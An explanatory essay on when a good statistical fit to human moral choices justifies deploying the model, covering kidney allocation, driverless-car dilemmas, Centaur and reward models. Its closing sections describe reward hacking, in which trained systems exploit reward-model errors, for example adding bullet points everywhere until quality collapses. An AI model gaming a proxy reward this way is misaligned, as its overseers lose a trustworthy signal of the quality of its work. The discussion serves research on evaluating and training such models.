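# When does a good fit to human moral choices justify deploying the fitted model?

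## What is a fitted model of moral choice, and what would it mean to deploy one?

A fitted moral model is a statistical or machine-learned model whose parameters researchers have set to reproduce people's choices or verdicts in moral cases. The cases are usually short descriptions, such as two patients who need a kidney when only one is available, or a driverless car with failed brakes and people in its path. Once fitted, the model gives an answer for cases that nobody has judged. Psychologists and economists have long used choice models to explain behaviour. In the past decade, some computer scientists and philosophers have proposed using fitted moral models to help decide real cases, or to decide them outright.

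Deploying a fitted model is attractive partly because philosophers have argued for centuries about which moral principles are right, and some machines have to act before that argument is settled. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, respond to this disagreement by proposing to aggregate people's opinions on particular dilemmas. There are also practical reasons. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and told that a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney and no time to read their charts, and he presumably liked some of them more than others. Roughly 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, so people make choices like this all the time.

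### From choices to weights

Kidney allocation has become a standard test case. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a participant reads about two invented patients, A and B, and says who should get the only kidney. Eight features describe each patient, including the life-years a transplant would add, the years already spent on the waiting list, the number of child dependents and the number of past violent crimes. A session contains 60 pairs. For most pairs, a computer draws the feature values at random, so the patients usually differ in several respects and the participant has to trade one consideration against another. Each answer becomes a row of data containing both patients' features and the choice.

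The logistic choice model turns those rows into weights. It gives every feature one weight and assumes that only the differences between the two patients matter:

log-odds of choosing A = sum over features of weight × (A's value − B's value)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. When they are zero, the two choices are equally likely, and when they are positive, A is more likely.

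An invented model with two features gives a weight of 0.08 to each life-year gained and 0.2 to each year waited. Patient A would gain 20 years and has waited 3; patient B would gain 10 and has waited 5. A's ten extra life-years add 0.8 to the log-odds of choosing A, and B's two extra years of waiting subtract 0.4. The result is log-odds of 0.4, or odds of about 1.5 to 1, so the model predicts that people choose A about 60% of the time. Since 0.2 divided by 0.08 is 2.5, a year on the waiting list counts as much as 2.5 life-years gained. If B had waited 7 years instead of 5, the prediction would be 50%.

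To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights that make people's actual choices most probable. If participants keep picking the patient who has waited longer, the weight on waiting time goes up.

What the 60% means depends on whose choices the model was fitted to. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) fits a separate model to each participant, so a prediction of 60% describes one person who leans towards A but might choose B. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) pools 8,092 comparisons from 289 people, so 60% would be the chance that a randomly picked participant prefers A. That pooled 60% could come from a population in which nobody hesitates, with six people in ten certain that the kidney should go to A and four in ten certain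 that it should go to B. Noothigattu and colleagues combine the two approaches by fitting one model per voter and then averaging the weights.

The formula also assumes that the tenth year of waiting counts exactly as much as the first, but many people don't reason that way. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney decisions. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some people, for instance, care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many, and a single weight per dependent cannot represent that.

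A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function, in which a feature's effect can level off or depend on the value of another feature. It needs more data, and nobody can read its parameters as reasons. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) compared the two approaches on about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare. The network had over three thousand parameters, and the main logistic model had 22. The network did worse on small samples, but on the full data it predicted 76.8% of decisions correctly, compared with 75.6% for the logistic model.

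Language models can also predict moral choices, working from written descriptions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues further trained four fairly small open models on 3,960 choices about who should get a kidney. The best model's accuracy in predicting people's other choices rose from 58.0% to 76.7%. A small neural network trained only on those 3,960 choices reached 76.6%, and a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) reached 77.6%, so the language model's extra flexibility didn't improve accuracy here. Developers also fit reward models to human comparisons of AI outputs, often with the same pairwise formula, and then use them to train AI systems.

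### How to say that a model does well

In-sample fit is how well a model reproduces the data used to set its parameters. Freedman and colleagues work through a small case with three patients, in which 63 of 100 people prefer the first to the second, 72 prefer the first to the third, and 58 prefer the second to the third. The best-fitting model gives 64%, 71% and 59%. These are slightly off, even for the data used to fit the model, because it has only two adjustable parameters to match three percentages.

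A model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any data, so researchers hold some cases back. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions on cases from the same source that weren't used in the fitting. In the Dickerson experiment, 132 people each judged 40 pairs, and each person's first 30 answers were used for training and the last 10 for testing. A table that Agrawal and colleagues compiled of how people had answered each Moral Machine dilemma shows how fit differs from held-out accuracy. The table predicted those same answers with 80.4% accuracy, better than any of their models, and they meant it as a ceiling. It can't predict answers to a dilemma it doesn't contain.

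An out-of-distribution case involves a kind of case, range of values or population that the fitting data did not cover. Every patient in the survey by Freedman and colleagues was either 30 or 70 years old, so a 12-year-old patient would be out of distribution. The survey's participants were online workers, so predicting what transplant nurses would choose is also out of distribution. A logistic model's output does not show when this happens. For a child who would gain 50 years and an adult who would gain 10 and has waited just as long, the invented model above gives a 96% probability that the child is chosen, whether or not any participant judged a pair that included a child.

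A contested case is one on which informed people disagree. Dickerson and colleagues compare contested and uncontested cases of choosing which patient gets a kidney. When one patient is better on every count, typically more than 90% of people make the same choice, and so do untrained language models. When some features favor one patient and some favor the other, people split, and most of the models often side with the minority. These contested cases are where a model's answer would change who gets the kidney, and a hospital hardly needs a model for the rest.

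### Predicting, describing, deciding

If the kidney model does well on held-out choices, that is evidence that it predicts people's choices. It is easy to conclude as well that the model describes their values and should decide who gets the kidney, but the test did not measure either of those things.

A fitted model describes people's values only if its weights correspond to things they care about, but it can predict well without this. For example, younger patients usually gain more years of life from a transplant. If the data record life-years but not age, a model fitted to the choices of a participant who simply favours the young will put substantial weight on life-years. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask the reverse question, whether age and current health matter to people only as proxies for life expectancy, and say that answering it takes separate experiments.

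The size of a weight is not a safe guide either. Freedman and colleagues give each type of patient a score. The predicted chance that people choose patient A over patient B is A's score divided by the sum of both scores. A 30-year-old who rarely drinks and has no other illness scores 1.00, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scores 0.24. The model therefore predicts that about four in five participants would choose the first patient. But Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving the first patient more than four times as important, and Noothigattu and colleagues make the same point about a patient whom people prefer with a probability of 0.9. Each choice records which patient a participant preferred, but not by how much. If every participant thought A very slightly more deserving than B, A would win every time and the score ratio would be enormous.

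The claim that the model should decide is different because it concerns what ought to happen to the patients. Someone could accept that the weights capture the public's values perfectly and still hold that the public is mistaken, or that these participants had no standing to set the rule. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that a deep-learning system trained without human categories may predict which acts people will judge wrong, but it cannot show why people judge them wrong, "much less why they are wrong".

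Nobody can check the model's answer afterwards, as they could check a forecast of whether a patient will survive. Cousins and colleagues say kidney allocation has no "ground truth", and conclude that people who want to validate a model there have to understand and evaluate how it reaches its decisions.

Published work moves quickly between these claims. In its abstract, *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) presents a model "for building moral autonomous vehicles", says that the moral values of individuals and groups "can be inferred" from their judgements, and offers as evidence that the model predicts preferences accurately. Noothigattu and colleagues are more open about this step. They say they began by realising that the Moral Machine data could serve "not just to understand people, but also to automate decisions". They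 promise "credible" decisions, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), a critique, points out that they never equate a credible decision with an ethical one.

### Four kinds of use

How much the gaps between these claims matter depends on what the model is used for. The uses below are ordered by how much power they give the model over real cases, from least to most.

- **Research.** The model's output decides nothing, and its errors can even be useful. Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where their simple model and their neural network disagreed, and in this way found that people are less inclined to put criminals ahead of animals than they are other humans. New experiments confirmed it.
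- **Advice.** In advisory use a person decides after seeing the model's output. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose that the surgeon at 3 a.m. consult a model trained on the surgeon's own judgements in hundreds of earlier cases, and stop to think again if it disagrees. Programs that predict what an unconscious patient would have wanted could work in the same way.
- **Tie-breaking.** The model chooses only where other rules leave several options equal. Freedman and colleagues tested this in a simulated kidney exchange, a scheme in which patients swap willing but incompatible donors, and their weights chose only among plans that gave the same number of transplants.
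- **Binding decision.** In binding use the output settles the case. Noothigattu and colleagues propose this for a driverless car that has run out of technical ways to avoid a crash and of legal rules to follow. With a split second to act, the car would carry out whatever a model of 1.3 million Moral Machine voters ranked as least bad.

Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with significant human oversight. Such oversight would suit the surgeon's adviser fairly well, but it is hard to see how it could work for the car.

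Models of people's values already inform public decisions, too. Health agencies in several countries use survey-based values for states of health when they judge which treatments are worth paying for. In the United States, a composite score has set the order of patients waiting for a lung since 9 March 2023 (Jiang, Alderete and colleagues, 2026). According to the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the score's design drew on a mathematical model of the preferences implicit in the previous policy.

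## What does a good fit show, and what does it leave open?

Researchers usually argue for a fitted moral model by showing how closely it matches people's choices. Psychologists have often argued for their theories in the same way, which Roberts and Pashler called a mistake in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000). They wrote that when a model with adjustable parameters fits some data, a reader still needs to know which results the model could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and how likely any other result was to begin with.

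The logistic kidney model, for example, gives waiting time a single weight, positive or negative, so it can fit people who favour patients with longer waits or people who favour those with shorter ones. It cannot fit someone who, other things equal, prefers a patient who has waited five years to one who has waited either two or nine. If the survey's questions could not have revealed that pattern, a good fit is no evidence that it is absent.

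Sometimes the data are too limited to rule out many models. If 7 of 10 people choose the patient who has waited longer, the true share in the population could be 50% or close to 90%, so models with widely different predictions will all fit. And if one patient in every pair has the stronger claim on every criterion, any sensible model will fit, because all such models predict that people will choose that patient.

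Roberts and Pashler recommend working out which results a theory rules out, checking whether the actual results fall within those limits, and asking whether other plausible results would have fallen outside them. They found no theory in the history of psychology that rested mainly on good fits and led to demonstrable progress. They were writing about theories of the mind, though, and someone building a kidney model might reply that it only has to predict. That reply is fair if the model predicts choices that were not used to fit it.

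### Noise and held-out choices

Some of the variation in people's choices is accidental, because they misread a description, lose interest or press the wrong button. A flexible model fits these accidents along with the real pattern. As researchers add parameters, the model's fit to the original data keeps improving, but its accuracy on new choices improves only up to a point and then falls. A model can even fit a set of data better than the process that produced the data, because it has fitted more of the noise.

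In one Moral Machine dilemma, a car is heading for four people, and a dog and three cats are on the other side. More than 99% of the 649 participants let the car kill the people. Agrawal and colleagues looked up 44 very similar dilemmas, and in every one only 11% to 26% of participants made that choice. They attributed the 99% to noise, but chance alone could hardly produce it from 649 answers, so a recording fault or a few visitors answering repeatedly seems more likely. A model flexible enough to reproduce that figure would predict that participants favor animals over people in this dilemma but not in very similar ones.

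Held-out testing catches this kind of error, because accidents don't repeat themselves in new choices. The Moral Machine is well suited to it. The website collected about 40 million decisions from over two hundred countries, and its dilemmas combined twenty types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, with different car positions and crossing signals. Agrawal and colleagues used the dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They held back a fifth of the dilemmas rather than a fifth of the answers, so the models had to predict choices in situations that were missing from the training data. Their results are now about six years old:

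| Model | What it uses | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Whether saving a group means swerving, and whether the group is crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| Values only | A value for each type of character, added up for each group | 71.9% |
| Rules and values | Both of the above | 75.6% |
| Expanded model | Both, plus contrasts such as young against old, and combinations of them | 76.8% |
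| Neural network | The full description of the dilemma | 76.8% |

The comparison with the other models shows that people do more than add up the value of the lives at stake. The values-only model, which has no rule about swerving or breaking the law, still predicts nearly 72% of choices. Without the comparison, that figure might have looked like good support for the idea that people only add up these values.

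The 75.6% model had a worse problem with dilemmas in which a person is crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal is crossing legally on the other side. In one of these, it predicted that about 70% of participants would let the car kill the person, but about 30% did. The model subtracted points for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve, and together these penalties outweighed the extra value it gave a human over an animal. Agrawal and colleagues fixed this by adding a rule that puts humans ahead of animals, along with five other contrasts. Overall accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.0%.

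A model can get a whole class of dilemmas badly wrong, in a way almost anyone would find shocking, and lose less than half a percentage point on its average score. Held-out testing did not reveal the problem as long as the researchers looked only at that average.

### What an average can hide

A simple calculation shows how much an average can conceal. Suppose that a kidney model faces 1,000 held-out choices, of which 800 are easy and 200 are contested. It predicts 98% of the easy ones correctly and 58% of the contested ones:

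0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 78.4% + 11.6% = 90%

Most of the model's 90% accuracy comes from the easy cases. Of its 100 errors, 84 fall among the 200 contested choices, and replacing the model with a coin toss in those cases would only lower overall accuracy to 88.4%. A hospital told that the model is "90% accurate" may well assume that it is right nine times out of ten in every kind of case.

Reporting the two kinds of case separately solves part of the problem, but the 58% also needs interpreting. If 58% of people favour patient A and the rest favour B, a model that knows nothing about the individual cannot predict more than 58% of their answers. Inconsistent answers from the same person lower this maximum further. Low accuracy on contested cases can therefore mean that the model is poor or that people disagree, and these call for different responses.

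Held-out testing also misses any shortcut that works equally well in the training and test data. Agrawal and colleagues mention medical imaging models that had learned information specific to certain hospitals instead of signs of disease. That information would have improved the models' scores on test images from the same hospitals.

Something similar could happen with moral surveys. The designers of the Moral Machine deliberately varied six contrasts, including young against old, fit against fat and high status against low status. These were the first features that Agrawal and colleagues added to improve their model. People may care about these contrasts everywhere, or they may have noticed them because the website kept presenting them. Collecting more dilemmas from the same website can't show which explanation is right.

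### An ethical goal function for automated vehicles

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) set out to turn people's choices into a formula that a vehicle could use to rank its options. They recruited 89 people on a university campus in the Netherlands, most of them students, and removed two who failed attention checks. Each participant saw 24 scenarios from a set of 30 and, in each, chose one of two actions or neither. Six attributes described each action: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the situation, how much of a full life the victim had lived, whether the vehicle broke the law, and environmental damage.

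Gros and colleagues fitted one logistic model to scenarios with serious injuries or deaths and another to scenarios with minor injuries or none. They describe the fit as strong, with rho-squared values of 0.43 and 0.46. Rho-squared is zero when a model predicts no better than a baseline and approaches one as the model gets closer to predicting every choice with certainty.

These values are less impressive given their baseline, which assigns each of the three options a probability of one third. Participants chose "neither" only 3.4% of the time. A model that captured only this rate, and used no information about harm, age or the law, would already score roughly 0.26. More than half of the reported fit could therefore come from predicting that people rarely choose "neither". Roberts and Pashler raised this kind of concern when they asked what else could have fitted.

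Held-out accuracy gives a better idea of how much the attributes contribute. The researchers left out the "neither" answers, divided the data into five parts, and tested on each part after fitting to the other four. Accuracy averaged 63.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Before this test they had to simplify both models, because many pairs of parameter estimates were so strongly correlated that the data could not separate them. When estimates are this correlated, quite different sets of weights can fit almost equally well, so it would be risky to read any one set as a description of what people value.

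The goal function always picks an action from the low-harm group over one from the high-harm group, whatever their other attributes. This rule seems reasonable, and people in a pilot study chose that way, but it did not come from the main data. No scenario in the main experiment offered a choice between the two groups, so neither the fit nor the 63.8% tests the rule.

Gros and colleagues acknowledge that Dutch students do not represent everyone, that the scenarios were hypothetical and presented as text, and that the choices might reflect mental shortcuts instead of real preferences. Only 19% of participants thought that the six attributes completely covered what a vehicle should consider. Agreement between participants was 0.29 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, well below the 0.67 that researchers conventionally want even for tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues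 attribute this to genuine moral disagreement. They may be right, but such disagreement also means that many participants would reject the averaged function's choices. They call the model a first step and want to test it in realistic simulations.

Even so, they conclude that the attributes "capture real ethical reasoning". Neither the fit nor the accuracy can show that, because both concern which action people chose, not how they decided.

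### Predicting a choice and describing how someone made it

Psychologists who study expert judgement have known since the 1960s that a weighted sum can imitate a judge without describing the judge's reasoning. A doctor might apply a series of if-then rules to patients' test results, and a formula that multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up may still reproduce most of the diagnoses. This works because a worrying result usually makes the diagnosis more likely whether it is added to a total or checked against a cut-off.

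The kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues suggest that much the same is true of moral choices. No fixed set of weights describes all the ways the participants decided. One participant set aside a two-year difference in waiting time because it was small and decided by life expectancy. Another gave waiting time more weight in one pair than in another because the patients in that pair were more alike in other respects. Some people counted the points in each patient's favour, while others went with the single feature they cared about most. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether something mattered while explaining it.

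People's accounts of their own reasoning are not perfect evidence either. When the interviewers showed participants five descriptions of ways to decide, many said that weighting features and adding them up was closest to what they did. But they could only rank the features, not give them numerical weights. Some also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital.

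Cousins and colleagues tried to build such rules into the model itself. They replaced each weight with a function, h, which the computer learns from one person's choices:

log-odds of choosing A = sum over features of (h(A's value) − h(B's value))

Each feature has its own h, which can rise steadily, level off or jump at a threshold. Its shape can also depend on another feature, but in the experiments it could not switch between rising and falling. The ordinary logistic model is the special case where h is a weight times the feature's value.

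To test whether the method could find the right rule, they programmed an artificial decision-maker with a known rule. It gave a patient one point for gaining more life-years than the other, one for having any dependents and one for having waited more than six years, and added some random noise. Under this rule it makes no difference whether a patient has waited one year or six, but seven years is better than six. A logistic model treats the gap between one and six as five times as important as the gap between six and seven. Only the new model recovered the thresholds, but the logistic model predicted almost as many of the choices (74%, compared with 76%).

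With real people, the two models were even closer. Across two sets of kidney choices, from 15 and 40 participants, the new model averaged 90% accuracy in both and the logistic model averaged 90% and 89%. For one participant, the new model reached 78% and the logistic model 76%, a gap smaller than the typical variation between random splits of the data. Yet in the new model, the first dependent mattered much more to this person than the second, and life-years mattered only for patients without dependents. Neither pattern appeared in the logistic model.

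The researchers knew which account of the artificial decision-maker was true because they had written its rule, but for the real participant they had only the choices. Following Roberts and Pashler's argument, a better test would use pairs for which the models disagree. If two patients each have one dependent and differ only in life-years gained, the new model predicts that this participant will be indifferent, while a logistic model with any positive weight on life-years predicts a preference for the patient who gains more. A few dozen pairs like this would be better evidence of how the participant reasons than another thousand random ones.

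### The dispute over Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a model built to predict human choices in far more than moral matters. Centaur is a version of Llama, Meta's open language model, fine-tuned (trained further) on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

There is strong evidence that Centaur predicts human choices well. Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants and compared its predictions for them with those of specialised models that psychologists had developed for particular tasks. Centaur's were more accurate in all but one experiment. On a suitable average, it gave people's actual responses a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama before fine-tuning. It also did well when the researchers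 changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, and on several kinds of experiment missing from its training data, including one on moral decisions. Its uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took to make it.

In a set of economic games, Centaur also predicted people's responses more accurately (64%) than those of an artificial player with matched statistics (35%).

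Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to find an explanation that people can understand. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A second language model generated a possible rule, that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule got wrong, and found that people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. They revised the rule to combine its two parts instead of applying one after the other, and it then fitted as well as Centaur. Agrawal and colleagues had used their neural network in much the same way.

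The critics object to what people infer from this success. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, praise the data set and the scale of the work, but argue that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. They also argue that the same method could fit almost any data that has some regularity. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. If an experiment produced such results, they would count against those theories, whereas researchers could just train Centaur on the new data.

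The failure with the artificial player partly answers this. Once trained, Centaur makes predictions that can turn out wrong. But the limits on what it predicts come from the data and not from a theory stated beforehand, so its success does not support any particular theory of how people decide. Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur works from written descriptions of experiments, many of which originally used pictures or timed responses, and that nobody has given people those same written versions for comparison.

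Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, add that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour; birds and aeroplanes, for example, both fly. They tested this on the two-step task, the learning experiment behind the spaceship and magic-carpet stories. Other language models that were given information about the task's structure, but no special training on it, matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If models with such different training fit equally well, the fit cannot show which of them, if any, works the way people do.

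Both groups of critics accept that Centaur predicts behaviour well, and Binz and colleagues themselves say that turning it into a theory of cognition is the next step. The critics have the stronger argument about process so far. The expert-ratings study is the best evidence against them, but it explains people's behaviour, using a simple rule that the researchers wrote down and tested separately from Centaur.

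Whether accurate prediction is enough depends on how a fitted moral model is used. A hospital may need only accurate predictions to forecast how the public would react to a new allocation policy. But it might also tell a patient that she did not get a kidney because people think another patient's four extra years of waiting outweigh her two children. That explanation makes a claim about how people weigh these factors, which could be false even if the model predicted every choice in the survey.

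## Does the model hold on cases unlike those it was fitted to?

A fitted model can predict every choice in a survey and still be badly wrong about a kind of patient the survey left out. Testing the model on held-out choices cannot reveal this, because those choices come from the same survey.

Real cases can depart from the fitting data in four ways. A patient's life-years or waiting time may lie outside the range that the survey covered. Patients may differ in some respect that the survey never varied. A language model may receive the same facts in a different wording or layout. And the cases that matter most may be the ones with the highest scores. A survey draws its patients at random, but a hospital that ranks its waiting list acts only on the top of the ranking, which is also where overrated patients end up. (People's answers may change over time too, which would undo the fit even for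 familiar cases.)

### Beyond the range of the survey

The invented kidney model gives a weight of 0.08 to each life-year gained and 0.2 to each year waited. Suppose no patient in the survey would gain more than 25 years. A second version of the model has the same weights but stops counting life-years at 25. The two versions give identical probabilities for every pair in the survey, so they have the same in-sample fit and held-out accuracy.

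Now a child who would gain 60 years and has waited 1 needs the same kidney as an adult who would gain 20 and has waited 7. The log-odds of choosing the child are:

linear version: 0.08 × (60 − 20) + 0.2 × (1 − 7) = 3.2 − 1.2 = 2.0, or 88%

levelling version: 0.08 × (25 − 20) + 0.2 × (1 − 7) = 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, or 31%

The linear version would give the kidney to the child, and the levelling version would give it to the adult. More pairs from the same survey would not help to choose between the versions, because they agree on all such pairs. Whoever assumed the relationship was linear therefore decided the child's case, probably without noticing.

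The levelling version is plausible, since Cousins and colleagues included diminishing returns among the rules they took from the kidney interviews. A more flexible model, such as a neural network, doesn't solve the problem either, because the data don't determine the shape of its curve beyond 25 years.

A feature that the survey never varied is harder to spot, because the patient's record looks ordinary. Before their main survey, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people what a kidney policy ought to take into account. Respondents named age 80 times and dependents 18 times, and said 5 times that dependents should be ignored. The main survey covered only the three most popular categories, represented by age, drinking and skin cancer. A model fitted to it gives a single parent of three the same score as a childless patient of the same age, habits and health. Freedman and colleagues call their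 work a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange.

### Tests that can separate rival models

Researchers can test this by holding back a whole family of cases instead of a random sample. They might fit the kidney model to patients who would gain up to 15 years, then predict choices about patients who would gain 15 to 25. (Medical researchers go further with external validation, which tests a finished model on new people or places.) A model that fails such a test extrapolates badly even to cases just outside the range it was fitted to. Passing is weaker evidence, because both versions of the kidney model would pass and they still disagree about the child.

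Again, a case on which the rival models disagree is a better test, provided the researchers write down each prediction first. If 20 people judge the child and the adult, the linear version predicts that about 18 will choose the child, and the levelling version about 6. If 60% of a larger group chose the child, that would count against both versions and suggest that people stop counting extra years at around 40. People might also choose the child because they favour children, so a careful tester would add a pair in which a young adult has the large gain.

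A tester can change the wording of a language model's test cases while keeping the moral facts fixed. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, did this with dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine. Replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed the decisions of a small Llama 2 model, often to the opposite choice. Accuracy stayed high across the different wordings when there was no real dilemma, so the instability appeared in the cases where a model's answer would matter most.

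The reverse test keeps most of the words but changes the morally relevant facts. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies. In one, cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". Each of 374 Americans rated either the originals or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Their average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.9 to +0.5, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, barely moved, from −3.9 to −3.8.

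On the original scenarios, all four language models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. On the altered scenarios, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Centaur's was 0.61, slightly below that of the Llama model it was built from.

The near-perfect figures on the original scenarios were easy to reach because people rated every scenario as clearly good or clearly bad, with no average between −1.9 and +2.3. A model that gave one fixed score to all the good acts and another to all the bad ones would also have reached about 0.99. The altered scenarios require finer distinctions. Some are also bizarre, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and people disagreed about them more. All four language models are old, so newer ones may well do better.

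### When the model should give no answer

The people who deploy a model can also limit where it applies. The simplest rule is to withhold the prediction whenever a value lies outside the survey's range, which would send the child's case to a doctor or a committee. A more sensitive rule is to fit several models that match the data equally well and withhold the prediction where they disagree. The two kidney versions differ by 57 percentage points in the child's case but agree for all patients who would gain 25 years or less.

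Models can agree and still be wrong. If none of them has any information about dependents, they may all make the same mistake about the single parent of three.

Freedman and colleagues used their model's weights only to break ties. Their participants had always chosen between one patient and another, so the researchers thought it inappropriate to use the weights to decide whether one favoured patient should come before two others.

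Withholding some answers may also be justified inside the survey's range, because a model that must always name a patient hides people's hesitation over the choice. Dickerson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people often hesitated and disagreed over kidney dilemmas, even in controlled experiments.

The drawback of abstaining is that someone or something else then has to decide. A driverless car would need a fallback rule. A hospital that withheld scores from all children would also have to explain how a child without a score competes with an adult who has one.

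### How reward models cope with new requests

Most of the evidence about unfamiliar cases comes from reward models, because developers build many of them and can test them easily. These models score replies to requests rather than patients, but many use the same pairwise formula as the kidney model.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 reward models could adapt to what a user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four replies in different styles, and then four requests that each fit only one of the replies. In a task about the meaning of armed robbery, a terse, formal reply suits someone who wants a precise legal definition, and a chatty one suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

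The best reward model preferred the suitable reply in 70.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models had to pick from all four replies, the best score was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhou and Li also worded each request in three ways. The model with the best pairwise accuracy ranked the four replies in the same order all three times in only 58% of cases, though this test is strict because swapping two unsuitable replies counts as a failure. Language models wrote all the requests and replies, so results with real users could differ. The researchers checked a fifth of the tasks by hand.

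*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on individual tastes, using 2,830 pairs of good-quality replies in which only one reply covered what a particular user cared about. No model exceeded 76% accuracy in any of the three subject areas. Some errors were unavoidable, because the models were given the question but nothing about the user. Although the user's past questions were relevant, adding them lowered accuracy. Ma and colleagues attribute this to standard reward models' lack of training in using such histories.

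### Why optimising against a model finds its errors

Suppose a question has 1,000 possible replies. The reward model correctly scores 990 of them at 8 out of 10 or lower, but mistakenly gives the other ten, which are bad, 9 or more. It is right about 99% of randomly chosen replies. But training pushes an AI system towards the highest scores, and a system that becomes good enough at finding them will give one of the ten bad replies. Training rewards a high-scoring reply equally whether it is good or the model overrates it.

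A ranked waiting list has a milder version of this problem. The linear kidney model gives its highest scores to patients with extreme values, and the survey offers the least evidence about those patients.

Not every error does harm, though. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed how training changes the chance of each reply. In the simplest case, the internal score that makes a reply more likely grows at this rate:

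rate of growth = probability of the reply × (its reward − the average reward)

If the system gives a bad reply 20% of the time and that reply's reward is 0.3 above average, training pushes the system toward it with a strength of 0.06. If the system gives a bad reply once in 10,000 times and its reward is 0.9 above average, the push is only 0.00009. Errors about very rare replies therefore hardly matter at first, and neither do most errors that leave a bad reply's reward below average. Overrating a common bad reply does harm, but underrating a mediocre reply can even help, because the system might otherwise settle on it and never learn to give a better one.

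So the same reward model can be safe for training one system and harmful for training another. Ordinary benchmarks miss this because they count every error equally. Shang and colleagues used 13 reward models to train each of four small language models and compared the reward models' accuracy with how much the trained systems improved. The rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Adjusting the accuracy score to ignore errors that were probably harmless usually raised the correlation, but never to 0.4. In the main experiments, another reward model, rather than people, judged the improvement.

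Ma and colleagues report rank correlations for their benchmark of 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 replies and 0.37 when they used it for training, compared with 0.14 or less for two older benchmarks. They call their benchmark a faithful predictor, but they compared only six reward models, and correlations of this size could easily arise by chance with so few.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models with nearly equal benchmark scores and used each to train the same language model. They also checked how often a reward model chose the correct reply but gave a poor reason, such as preferring a comforting message because it used bullet points.

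| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on three benchmarks | 74.7%, 88.5%, 65.1% | 74.1%, 87.9%, 65.2% |
| Correct choices with a poor reason | 59.0%, 36.7%, 62.4% | 40.0%, 20.1%, 36.9% |
| Quality of the system trained with it | Collapsed | Kept improving |

The reward rose steadily in both training runs, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen no difference. A preference for bullet points does little harm while comforting messages happen to have them, but once training rewards bullet points, the system can add them to any message, comforting or not. Two models are too few to show that poor reasons caused the collapse, but the benchmarks did not predict it.

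A more accurate reward model can be worse for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had more votes. It was right on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges to copy its verdicts, and used those judges to train story-writing models. Judges that wrote out their reasoning copied the verdicts more accurately at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that answered directly produced better story-writing models, as rated by the large model.

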